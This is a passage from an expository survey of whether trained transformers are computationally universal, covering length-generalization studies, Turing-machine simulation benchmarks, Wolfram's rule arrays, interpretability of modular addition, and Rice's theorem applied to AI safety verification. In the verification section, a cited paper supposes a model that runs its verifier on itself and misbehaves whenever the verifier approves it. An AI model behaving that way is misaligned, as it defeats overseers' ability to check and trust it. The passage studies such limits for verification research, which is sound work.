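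In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Malach and colleagues (2024) relied on copying of this kind. In a Turing Program, each step of the chain of thought copies the previous one with a small edit, such as one more digit of a multiplication. Transformers trained on these traces solved longer arithmetic problems and simulated longer runs of randomly generated Turing machines. Hou and colleagues also proved that a transformer can carry out such programs, provided that the machine never produces the same short run of symbols twice. This is a strong restriction, since even a long row of 0s violates it, and Kraus and colleagues point out that it makes full universality impossible.

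A model can log changes to the tape, as in many of the constructive proofs, instead of copying it. It must then find the latest entry for a square. In an ordinary log, counting the writes of each symbol to that square doesn't identify the latest one, because two writes of 0 and one write of 1 could have come in any order.

Kraus and colleagues got around both problems. They give every square of the tape its own marker token, so the input 101 becomes 1 m1 0 m2 1 m3. The model can go to the right square by matching markers and doesn't have to copy the surroundings. In the log, each entry records the old value as well as the new one, and only if the value changed. Suppose square m2 starts as 0 and the log contains these entries for it:

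| Entry | Times the square became 1 | Times it stopped being 1 | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 → 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 → 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The square holds a 1 exactly when the second column exceeds the third by one. If the square had started as 1, the model would add one to the second column. The order of the entries no longer matters, and C-RASP is good at comparing two counts.

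Each step of a one-tape machine takes four tokens: the machine's state, the marker for the current square, a separator and the change. From these traces, the idealised learner can learn to extend the run of any Turing machine, and the chain grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

The theorem needs an unlimited supply of markers. A real model has a limited context window, and Kraus and colleagues note that half as many markers as there are tokens in the window would be enough. They start the numbering at a random point in each example to train markers that short inputs would never reach. Spelling the markers with ordinary digits would avoid new tokens, but the vocabulary would then be fixed again and the TC0 limit would return.

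### Does the new format help real training?

Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers, with six layers and about 25 million weights, on problems of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. These are the results:

| Task | Ordinary chain of thought | Improved format |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of a bit string | Failed on longer strings | Worked up to twice the training length with a change log |
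| Truth value of a Boolean formula | Generalized worse | Clearly better with markers |
| Five objects after a series of swaps | Generalized worse | Worked up to 1.7 times the training length with markers, and better still with a change log as well |

The parity result is striking because the better trace contains less information. For 0010100, the ordinary trace gives the running parity after every bit: even, even, odd, odd, even, even, even. The change log is even, odd, even. The model has to find the matching input bit to continue the ordinary trace, but to continue the change log it only has to alternate between "even" and "odd" until it has written one more token than there are 1s in the input.

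An analysis of errors in a simpler version of the swapping task supports the theory. Markers greatly reduced copying mistakes. On longer problems, most remaining mistakes were wrong updates to the state, and these stayed rare with the change log.

Still, Kraus and colleagues' experiments were more favourable to generalization than ordinary training is. They reported the best three of seven runs for each format, chosen using a validation set that included lengths beyond the training range. For the swapping task, they also gave extra weight to the tokens that matter most. When they trained on up to 50 swaps, only one run with both improvements generalized, possibly because the networks needed more training.

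They also tested three pretrained models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B, on formulas and swaps of length 10 to 30, with five worked examples in the prompt and plain numbers as markers. The numbers generally improved accuracy, especially on longer problems. Without them, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they stopped following the instructions.

All three models also did much better at giving the final values of variables in a short program when comments such as "9 → 0" recorded each change. This second test is weaker evidence for the theory because the comments also repeat the value the model has to report.

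Nobody retrained these models, so some of their failures were failures of prompting, as Lewandowski and colleagues would expect. But the better prompts used a notation that somebody had designed for the task. For everyday problems, it is often unclear what the "squares" are, and Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that defining a change log for them can be tricky.

The negative theorem doesn't rule out success at particular lengths either. Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku model, for example, kept working far beyond its training lengths, though it needed only a fixed amount of memory.

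### How long do the training examples have to be?

The idealised learner eventually gets every C-RASP task right, but Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't give the training length at which this happens. Yang and colleagues proved that no general method can calculate this length. Even for programs that nest one count inside another just once, the required length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size.

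C-RASP can express equations between whole numbers, using the number of times each letter occurs in a string as the value of a variable. One program might accept a string only if its letter counts satisfy

$$x^2 = 61y^2 + 1, \qquad y \geq 1.$$

The smallest solution has $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$. This program answers no on every string with fewer than a billion letters, so training on those strings can't distinguish it from a program that always answers no. No general method can decide whether such an equation has a solution, so no general method can calculate how long the training strings must be.

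Yang and colleagues found a more manageable limit for transformers that use a fixed number of digits throughout. Training strings whose length is exponential in the size of the program are enough, and in the worst case at least one string that long is necessary. Many useful programs need much shorter strings. But someone who sees a network succeed on every length tested so far usually can't calculate whether it has learned the procedure or something that will fail on longer ones.

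Making the model bigger doesn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but couldn't add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers allowed models to add 60-digit ones, so the length of the training examples mattered more than the size of the model.

### Teaching a language model to imitate a machine

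In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied machine-like traces to a full language model, Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote Python programs for 18 tasks, including addition, knapsack problems and other standard algorithms. Each program printed a chain of thought as it ran, writing out loops as a sequence of small steps and starting each step with the values it needed. The model therefore had to fetch a value from far back in the text before using it, rather than doing both at once.

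After training on short problems, the model got 97% of short additions right, 92.5% of medium ones and 86.5% of long ones. An earlier method that adds index numbers to the digits scored 57%, 34.5% and 24%. These index numbers are an earlier form of Kraus and colleagues' markers, so markers alone may not be enough when the rest of the trace is hard to learn.

Results on other algorithms varied more. On a task that a greedy algorithm can solve, accuracy was 91.8% on medium problems and 62% on long ones. It fell to 20.6% and 11.2% when the training traces didn't lay out every step in order. Even with every step laid out, the model hadn't learned the procedure exactly, because its accuracy dropped about 30 points on longer problems, but it had clearly learned far more than a table of short cases.

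The recipe is universal in that one can print a trace for any algorithm, but each algorithm needed its own program and training data. A universal computer has to carry out a new procedure when given a new program as input, and success on 18 trained procedures doesn't test that ability.

### Training on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues generated data by running programs on universal Turing machines and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. The ideal predictor for such data is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that fits the symbols so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, but a network might approximate it. Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from this data.

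A network that predicts a universal machine's output is not necessarily universal itself. The machine may run for a long time before printing its next symbol, whereas a network that predicts each symbol in one pass has a fixed number of layers. The network can learn regularities in the output without being able to reproduce every computation behind it.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what happens when a network comes close to the ideal predictor but doesn't match it. Suppose its average loss is $\eta$ bits above the minimum, and a particular program accounts for a share $w$ of the training data. On that program, the network's extra prediction error can be as large as roughly

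$$\frac{\eta}{w},$$

although averaged over all programs it is only about $\eta$. For a program of $K$ bits, $w$ is about $2^{-K}$, so the possible error doubles with every extra bit.

A low average loss is weak evidence that a network is universal, because universality covers every program, including rare ones. For example, a network might guess at random for a million symbols after an opening sequence that has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing. This raises its average total loss per sequence by at most 0.001 bits, which nobody would notice. But on a program that always produces this opening, the network's predictions are useless for those million symbols.

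### How many steps do trained models get right?

In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines by Large Language Models*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) gave a language model the rules of 116 randomly generated Turing machines and tested how long it followed them correctly. The machines had up to eight states and 64 symbols on the starting tape, and halted after 8 to 128 steps. The prompt explained how to carry out a step, and the model wrote out the new tape after each one until it made a mistake. This comes close to testing whether a trained model acts as a universal machine on ordinary input.

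*Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead used tag systems, which delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) asked models to look up a series of words in a list and add the numbers beside them. It measured how many words a model could handle in one reply and still get the total right at least 80% of the time.

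The last column below gives the accuracy per step that would produce each result if every step were equally reliable:

| Test | Model | Result | Accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machines (Lima and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Just under 25% of runs still correct at step 60 | 97.7% |
| Tag systems (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 26% of runs correct for up to 30 steps | 95.6% |
| Tag systems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% | 98.8% |
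| Tag systems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99.8% |
| Running sums (Sinha and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 99.8% |
| Running sums | Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 99.95% |
| Running sums | GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 99.99% |

Lima and colleagues describe the 25% as the chance of getting a single step right, but by their own definition it is the share of runs with no mistake up to that point. The model was therefore much more reliable on each step than their description suggests. Still, accuracy dropped sharply after 20 steps for all four models they tested, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 completed any 128-step run. Kraus and colleagues' theory predicts errors on tasks like this one, which requires copying a long tape of just two symbols at every step.

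Small gains in accuracy matter a great deal over long runs. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. At GPT-5's rate in the table, it would be about 6,800 steps, far fewer than the nearly one million that a single head movement can take in Schuurmans and colleagues' Lag system.

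In practice, the chance of an error varies from step to step. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers and found that models without extended reasoning made more mistakes when the record already contained some. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but training them to reason before answering did, at least for the Qwen3 models they tested. In Lima and colleagues' experiment, models did better when they had access to their earlier steps. The two findings are compatible because that experiment stopped each run at the first mistake, so the record was always correct.

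Wu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro continue ten tag systems for up to 1,000 steps. Its first mistake came between steps 16 and 683, depending on the system. They conclude that such a model inevitably fails because it generates text one token at a time. That doesn't follow, since Llama 4 generates text the same way and runs its Lag system without mistakes. However, the software around Llama 4 stores the string, while Gemini had to keep track of it itself.

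*L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025), which has models trace the execution of simple programs, also found that every model got worse as the traces became longer. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which can probably sustain longer computations. The running sums are also a fairly weak test of step-by-step computation, because a model could add the numbers in any order or in parallel. Random Turing machines don't usually allow that, so testing the newest models on them, with much longer runs and tapes that grow, would be more informative.

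## Do trained networks resemble typical programs?

Tests of length generalization check one procedure at a time. Wolfram's ideas suggest a way to infer universality without such tests. If most programs with complicated behaviour are universal, and trained networks are typical of them, then a trained network with complicated inner workings is probably universal too. But training may select unusual programs, in which case this inference fails.

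### Learning with rule arrays

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram looked for the simplest system that can still learn. He settled on the rule array, which is like a cellular automaton except that each cell in each row can use a different rule, often one of two. These choices of rule take the place of a network's weights. To train an array, he changes one rule at random, runs the array again, and keeps the change unless the result is further from the goal.

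One goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and survives for exactly 50 steps. The available rules were Rule 4, which leaves a lone black cell unchanged, and Rule 146, which turns it white. An easy solution is to use Rule 4 everywhere except for one Rule 146 in the cell's path at the step where the pattern should end. The random search usually doesn't find this solution, and most of the arrays it does find produce a complicated pattern that happens to die out at the right time.

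A harder goal was to learn a step function, which jumps between fixed values. The position of a black cell in the top row stood for $x$, and the position of one in the bottom row stood for $f(x)$. After 50,000 random changes, the array came close to computing the function. Other runs produced different arrays that nearly always worked, and Wolfram could not find a recognisable mechanism in any of them.

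He also trained arrays of AND and XOR gates to compute the update rules of elementary cellular automata. Rule 110, for example, can be written as

$$\text{new centre} = c \oplus r \oplus cr \oplus lcr,$$

where $l$, $c$ and $r$ are the left, centre and right cells, multiplication is AND and $\oplus$ is XOR. An engineer can lay this formula out as an array whose parts are easy to follow. But that array is larger than the ones training finds, which look random.

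Wolfram concludes that training searches a huge supply of complicated behaviour and keeps whatever happens to fit the goal, rather than building mechanisms. It is like building a wall from the stones lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those stones were there. Wolfram Media (2025), which published the essay as a book, describes machine learning in this view as "less about hidden design and more about sampling complexity".

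### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram's explanation relies on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its result with much less effort than running it step by step. Rule 90 is reducible. After $2^m$ steps, a cell is 1 only if exactly one of the two starting cells $2^m$ places to its left and right was 1, and it is 0 otherwise. So one can predict a cell 1,048,576 steps ahead by looking at two starting cells. Rule 30 appears to have no such shortcut.

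According to Wolfram, irreducible processes are so varied that, for almost any goal, one of them will fit. Small changes to them also have nearly random effects, so the search rarely gets stuck permanently. But an irreducible process has no explanation much shorter than a record of its steps. Wolfram therefore expects no general account of how trained systems work, though he allows for "pockets" of regularity within them.

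The experiments are good evidence that a very crude search can train a very simple system and can miss a tidy solution. They are weaker evidence of irreducibility, which Wolfram mostly infers from how the patterns look. The idea is also hard to apply to an array with a fixed number of rows, because such an array has no long-run behavior to predict.

The training method may also cause some of the mess. When Wolfram started from a uniform array, tried every possible change and always made the best one, he got a slow but very mechanical solution to the lifetime problem, but the same method got stuck on the step function. Gradient descent also follows the steepest improvement, though in small continuous steps, so the random search may be a poor guide to how tidy gradient descent's solutions are.

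### From complicated to universal

Trained systems could be full of irreducible behaviour without being universal. Wolfram compares rule arrays to feed-forward networks, in which data passes through each rule once, and ordinary cellular automata to recurrent networks, which apply the same rule repeatedly. Rule 110's universality depends on being able to apply its rule indefinitely. An array with 50 rows always finishes in 50 steps, just as a forward pass finishes after a fixed number of layers.

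A language model in a decoding loop does reuse its weights. Wolfram suggests that a transformer, if simplified far enough, would become something like a tag system, and some tag systems are universal. But he is describing what such systems can do, and he did not train one.

Rule arrays also take more information to specify than the programs behind Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence. The rule table of an elementary cellular automaton takes eight bits. A 50-by-50 array with two rules to choose from takes 2,500 bits, and a large network takes billions of numbers. With so many possible settings, the typical ones may be a poor guide to those that training selects.

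Wolfram also thinks that training usually fails when the target itself is irreducible. His minimal transformer could continue a sine wave but not a more complicated curve. His later Wolfram Institute essay, *What’s Special about Life?* (2025), has a cleaner test using four-colour cellular automata. He picked a rule at random, took the row it produced as the target, and searched for a rule that would produce the same row, so at least one solution had to exist. 10,000 random changes were enough to find a match when the original pattern was simple, but when it was complicated, the best rules still made many errors.

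A network that is universal on ordinary inputs has to reproduce irreducible computations exactly. If Wolfram is right, training that rewards only the final result will rarely produce such a network. A chain of thought makes the task much easier, because the network only has to learn one small step at a time.

### What selection does to typical behaviour

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram guessed that most rules are universal, but he exempted rules selected for simple behaviour. Trained networks are also selected, so whether his guess applies to them depends on how much selection changes them.

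The Wolfram Institute essay tests this on cellular automata. One goal was a row with equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps. In the example Wolfram describes, complicated patterns appeared early in the search, then gradually disappeared as the rule got closer to the goal. After about 4,000 changes, the rule met the goal exactly and its pattern was almost completely simple.

Wolfram also measured the patterns by compressing them with standard software. On average, the compressed size rose early in the search and later fell. The successful rules' final patterns compressed much better than those of random rules, apart from the very simple ones. Most rules that he selected for a purpose showed visible mechanisms with patches of complicated behaviour between them.

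The result depended on how demanding the goal was. Rules selected only to survive for exactly 50 steps kept much of their complexity, presumably because that goal is too loose to remove it. In another test, rules had to produce equal numbers of all four colours. Many did so by luck and failed if Wolfram changed one cell. When he required the result to survive such changes, the exact solutions were usually simple.

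This changes how much one can infer from the 2024 essay, since a fixed lifetime was one of its main examples. Language models have a far more demanding training goal, because they have to predict a huge number of different texts. Wolfram's later argument implies that a more demanding goal should favour visible mechanisms. But the argument is about goals that are simple to compute, and predicting human writing isn't simple to compute. He also expects leftover complexity when a search stops before fully reaching its goal, as language model training normally does. So it's unclear from his later work whether language models should have visible mechanisms.

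### What networks with random weights compute

Wolfram starts from a space of programs in which complicated behaviour is common, but neural networks with random weights often behave simply, at least in a single pass.

A single artificial neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose it has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if their weighted sum is above zero. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, all seven are negative with probability $2^{-7}$, or 1 in 128, and then the neuron answers "no" to every input. There are 128 possible inputs. If one filled in the answers by tossing coins instead, the probability of getting "no" every time would be

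$$2^{-128} \approx 3 \times 10^{-39}.$$

Choosing weights at random is therefore very different from choosing functions at random.

A single neuron can compute only a few kinds of function, so larger networks are a better test. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis drew random weights for networks with seven inputs and two hidden layers, and recorded the 128 answers each network gave. Functions whose lists of answers compress well came up far more often than the others. Louis and other colleagues later found that this bias weakens in some networks with S-shaped activation functions and large random weights.

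Randomly chosen programs are also biased towards simple results, because there are many ways to pad a short program with useless instructions without changing its output. Random networks may therefore resemble random programs in this respect.

This bias is evidence that simple solutions have an initial advantage in training, since they take up a large share of the possible weights. It doesn't rule out universality, because a simple rule can be universal when applied repeatedly. Rule 110, for example, has a table of just eight entries. Lewandowski and colleagues' untrained networks could likewise run a universal system with a suitable codebook and a loop.

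### The program synthesis hypothesis

Many researchers who study the insides of trained networks hold nearly the opposite view from Wolfram's. According to the program synthesis hypothesis, training works because it searches efficiently for simple programs, made of reusable parts, that explain the data. Supporters see training as a practical method related to Solomonoff induction.

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues found some of the best-known evidence of program-like structure in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Its car detector combined the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which used simpler detectors for shapes and edges. Other parts of the network used the same edge detectors to detect other objects. This is much more like a program with shared subroutines than a collection of irregular parts that happen to fit together.

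A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues suggests that the data matter as well. An image classifier could memorise a training set with randomised labels, but the same design, trained on the real labels, could also classify new images. In both cases the network was large enough to store a lookup table. Supporters of the hypothesis argue that training found a simpler program when the data allowed one.

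No one has yet stated the hypothesis precisely. A lookup table and a clever algorithm can give the same answers, so the word "program" has to refer to how a network gets its answers. But the weights can change smoothly from one method to another, with no obvious point where the first program ends and the second begins. It is also unclear how gradient descent, which only uses information about nearby settings of the weights, could find simple programs so much faster than known general searches such as Levin's.

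Even supporters needn't expect every network to be tidy. Programs produced by artificial evolution tend to have recognisable parts with many fragile connections between them. Trained networks may be similar, which would be close to Wolfram's later picture of mechanisms mixed with patches of complexity.

### How a small transformer learned to add

The clearest example of a mechanism found by training comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a study of small transformers trained on modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 70 plus 60 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

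In the main example, the network trained on about 30% of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose from chance to nearly perfect, an effect known as grokking.

By then the network had learned to add by rotation. It represents each number $a$ by points on several circles, one for each of a few frequencies $k$:

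$$\big(\cos(w_k a),\ \sin(w_k a)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

Adding two numbers now means adding their angles. Call the two angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The attention and later layers add them by multiplying sines and cosines, using the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

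The network then compares the result with every candidate answer $c$. As Nanda, in *grokking paper*, explains, this amounts to rotating the sum back by $c$, which gives the score

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other one. A single frequency isn't very reliable, because some wrong answers score almost 1 as well. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. For 70 + 60, with frequencies 14, 35 and 41, the scores for three candidates are:

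| Candidate | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Frequency 41 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.306 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.827 |

At frequency 14 alone, 25 is nearly as good an answer as 17. The other frequencies make the difference clear.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by examining the weights and activations, and by removing particular frequencies to see how the network's behaviour changed. They also found that the sudden improvement had gradual causes. The rotation mechanism grew while the network still relied on memorised answers, and training later removed the memorisation.

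This is strong evidence against the idea that trained networks never have a short explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the same addition table looks like a mass of separate entries in ordinary terms but has a simple structure when described in terms of waves. Someone who looked only at the raw weights might have concluded that the network had no mechanism. But the mechanism is nowhere near universal, since it performs one task for one modulus, with only 12,769 possible inputs.

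### Do other networks use the same mechanism?

Later researchers found that the method varies between networks. Some, nicknamed "clocks", add the two angles as described above. Others, nicknamed "pizzas", average the two points on the circle, which gives a point in the direction halfway between them. Changing the training settings could change which method a network learned, and some networks used both.

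In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these are versions of one method. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together at its frequency, and the correct answer is the one that belongs to every group. This resembles using the Chinese Remainder Theorem to find a number from its remainders after several divisions. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

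They also proved that a network needs few frequencies. For a modulus of 113, six randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer's score beats every other by more than 10% of the maximum. For a modulus of a million, 13 are enough. In trained networks with one to four layers, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

Wolfram's arrays differed from run to run in the same way, and he took this as a sign that they had no common mechanism. The networks trained on modular addition turned out to have one despite their differences, but researchers took several years to find it, even though the task is very simple. The lack of an obvious mechanism in a larger system is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

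Researchers have also found the rotation method in other kinds of network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found it in a recurrent network whose final calculations matched the sines and cosines of the sum to within 1%. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same products of sines and cosines in a model that generates a picture of the answer. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), researchers have seen similar features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic. That paper also explains why a simple two-layer network learns one frequency at a time, starting with the strongest.

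Given these results, the mechanism is unlikely to be an accident of one network. But researchers chose modular addition for its unusually neat mathematical structure, so the results don't show that most of what a language model does has an equally short description.

### Turning trained transformers back into programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They trained small transformers on various tasks with inputs of up to about 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of up to 150, then tried to rewrite each transformer as a short program in a language related to C-RASP.

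Their method first translates a transformer exactly into a program, assuming that a linear formula can replace its layer normalisation. The program can be enormous, because it has a separate line for every route that information can take through the layers. The researchers then remove every part that makes little difference to the output and replace some of the remaining parts with simple standard operations. They count a program as successful if it gives the same response as the transformer on at least 90% of test inputs.

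One transformer found the most frequent letter in a string. Its exact translation into a program had 16,201,616 lines, but the simplified version had only three, which count how often each letter occurs and give the most common one the highest score. Another network, trained to copy strings without repeated symbols, used an induction head, a mechanism that finds where the current symbol appeared earlier and copies the symbol that came after it.

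| Tasks | Worked on longer inputs | Did not work on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 had short programs | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 had short programs | 0 of 3 |

The pattern supports the program synthesis hypothesis for networks that work beyond their training lengths. Networks that don't may be closer to Wolfram's picture, with tangled solutions that only happen to fit the training examples. A failed attempt doesn't prove this, since the method can also fail for technical reasons, as it did with one bracket-matching network whose layer normalisation could not be simplified.

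The tasks were small, and Huang and colleagues chose the networks partly for how well they handled longer inputs. They doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data are so varied. It might still contain short programs for particular tasks, such as the induction heads that other researchers have found in real language models.

### Complicated internals and universality

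Wolfram's experiments and the interpretability studies disagree about how often training produces a mechanism that people can understand. That is a separate question from universality:

| | Universal with enough memory | Not universal |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mechanism | A microprocessor | The network for modular addition |
| No clear mechanism | An untrained network with a codebook and a loop | Wolfram's trained rule arrays |

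The hash function SHA-256, which computes fingerprints of files, is another example of complexity without universality. It scrambles each block of data in 64 rounds, its output looks random, and no one knows a shortcut for predicting that output. But it keeps only 256 bits of results from one block to the next, so it can't serve as a general-purpose computer.

A universal machine can also look disorganized when studied with the wrong methods. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running old video games. They recorded the activity of its transistors, disabled them one by one, and learned very little about how the chip processes information, even though engineers had designed every part of it.

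A more useful way to search for universality inside a network would be to look for a part that reads a rule from the input and applies it to other data. Wolfram trained a small rule array that reads the table of a logical function, such as OR, from its input and applies that function to the rest of the input. The array handles only a limited set of functions and stops after applying the function once, so it isn't universal.

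## What changes in an analysis if universality is assumed?

Assuming universality changes an analysis only if some conclusion depends on it. Writers have used the assumption to argue that nobody can verify advanced AI systems, that language models can reason generally, and that training approximates an ideal method of prediction. Each of these arguments depends on universality to some extent, but usually less than it seems to.

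### Rice's theorem and AI safety

Rice's theorem (1953) is about properties of what a program computes, not of how someone wrote it. "Never outputs the password" is such a property, while "has at most 100 states" isn't. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Let $\varphi_i$ be the function that program number $i$ computes, and let $P$ be the set of functions with some non-trivial property. Then no algorithm can determine, for every $i$, whether

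$$\varphi_i \in P.$$

The proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine on an arbitrary input and outputs the password if the machine halts. This program is unsafe if and only if the machine halts, so a method that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that every non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about arbitrary AI models in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They imagine a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on itself. The model misbehaves if the verifier approves it and behaves well if the verifier rejects it.

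*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every function. Someone could still prove that a particular system is safe, even if that system is universal. For example, if a filter checks every answer from a universal system and replaces any that contains the password with a blank reply, the password never gets out, whatever the system computes. Melo and colleagues propose a filter like this for models that always halt, and argue that developers should build guarantees into a system's design instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards.

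Rice's theorem doesn't depend on whether the system under test is universal either. It applies to a checker that has to handle all programs, including ones that stop immediately. If a particular agent is universal, there is also a limit on predicting its behavior from its input, because no method can determine for every prompt whether the agent would ever finish, given unlimited time and memory. This limit doesn't affect the filter, which doesn't have to predict anything.

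### What a limit on steps changes

Melo and colleagues note that a single forward pass always halts. If the input has a fixed length of $L$ bits, one can run the model on all $2^L$ inputs and check every output, so its safety is decidable in principle. If the model instead runs in a loop until it produces a stop signal, halting is no longer guaranteed unless the number of steps is capped.

The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the number of states to check is closer to $2^{80}$ than to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, but $2^{80}$ is still about $10^{24}$.

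If prompts can have any length, verification can be undecidable even for networks that answer in a single pass. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every network in a class of idealised single-pass transformers, whether there is a text to which it answers "yes". This holds even if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

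None of these networks is universal. The difficulty is that a single pass can check a finished record of a long computation, because it can check all the steps at once. A network could therefore answer "yes" only to a complete and correct log of a certain Turing machine halting. Such a log exists only if the machine halts. (Sälzer and colleagues' own proof uses arrangements of tiles instead of logs.)

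Yang and colleagues relied on a similar fact about C-RASP, whose programs also lack loops. No algorithm can determine for every pair of C-RASP programs whether they accept the same strings, so no general method can calculate how long the training examples have to be. A question about a network can therefore be undecidable even if the network is not universal.

Sälzer and colleagues also found conditions that make their question decidable:

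| Texts | Numbers in the network | Can an algorithm decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Any length | Precision grows with the text | No |
| Up to a fixed length | Any computable precision | Yes, but the problem is at least NP-complete |
| Any length | Fixed number of bits | Yes, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard |

No known polynomial-time method solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and mathematicians have proved that none exists for a NEXPTIME-hard problem. The last row is the closest to practice because real models use a fixed number of bits, although the hardness proof allows unusual position encodings. These results concern the networks in a class that are hardest to verify, and a particular network may be much easier.

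Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though often intractable, but argues that an AGI needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might turn itself into. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. For any Turing machine, one can write a logical sentence that describes a run that halts. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence if and only if the machine halts. A method for deciding whether any given sentence is false in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

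But a developer who runs a system in one data centre needs a guarantee for that data centre, not for hardware of every finite size. Self-modification is a harder case. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether its safety will survive the next change. A developer could still reject any change that comes without a proof of safety, but this would also reject some safe changes. Gumbau Mezquita lists this approach, known as proof-carrying code, among measures that sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. The theorem gives no estimate of how many useful changes a system would lose.

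### Is universality evidence of general reasoning?

The LessWrong post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (eggsyntax, 2024) discusses whether language models can reason in general, meaning carefully and step by step in situations that are new to them. It cites Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about chains of thought as part of the evidence that they can. The post concludes that, given the theorem, nobody can rule out general reasoning as impossible, but that the theorem doesn't show that training produces it.

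The universality theorem refutes the claim that no transformer, whatever its weights, could carry out long step-by-step procedures. It doesn't refute the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that language models match problems to ones they have seen, and so can't solve truly new ones. A universal computer only has to carry out a program that someone gives it. A clerk with enough paper could do that without any insight, but finding a good procedure for an unfamiliar problem is a different ability.

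Universality is also probably too common among released models to distinguish good reasoners from bad ones. If both are equally likely to be universal, a model's universality isn't evidence of how well it reasons.

A test result changed eggsyntax's mind. The 2024 post had reported that language models were bad at planning how to rearrange coloured blocks, and that even the largest scored almost nothing when researchers disguised the wording. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, then did much better on both versions. Four months after the first post, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) said the new research justified a significant update towards the view that language models can reason generally. The universality of transformers with a chain of thought had not changed in that time. The AI proofs in complexity theory in 2026 are much stronger evidence of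 general reasoning than any universality theorem.

Reliability predicts more about a model's performance than universality does. The first post reports an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that models fail at long tasks because small errors add up. Measuring how often a model gets a step wrong can predict which tasks it will fail, while a universality proof applies equally to every computable task.

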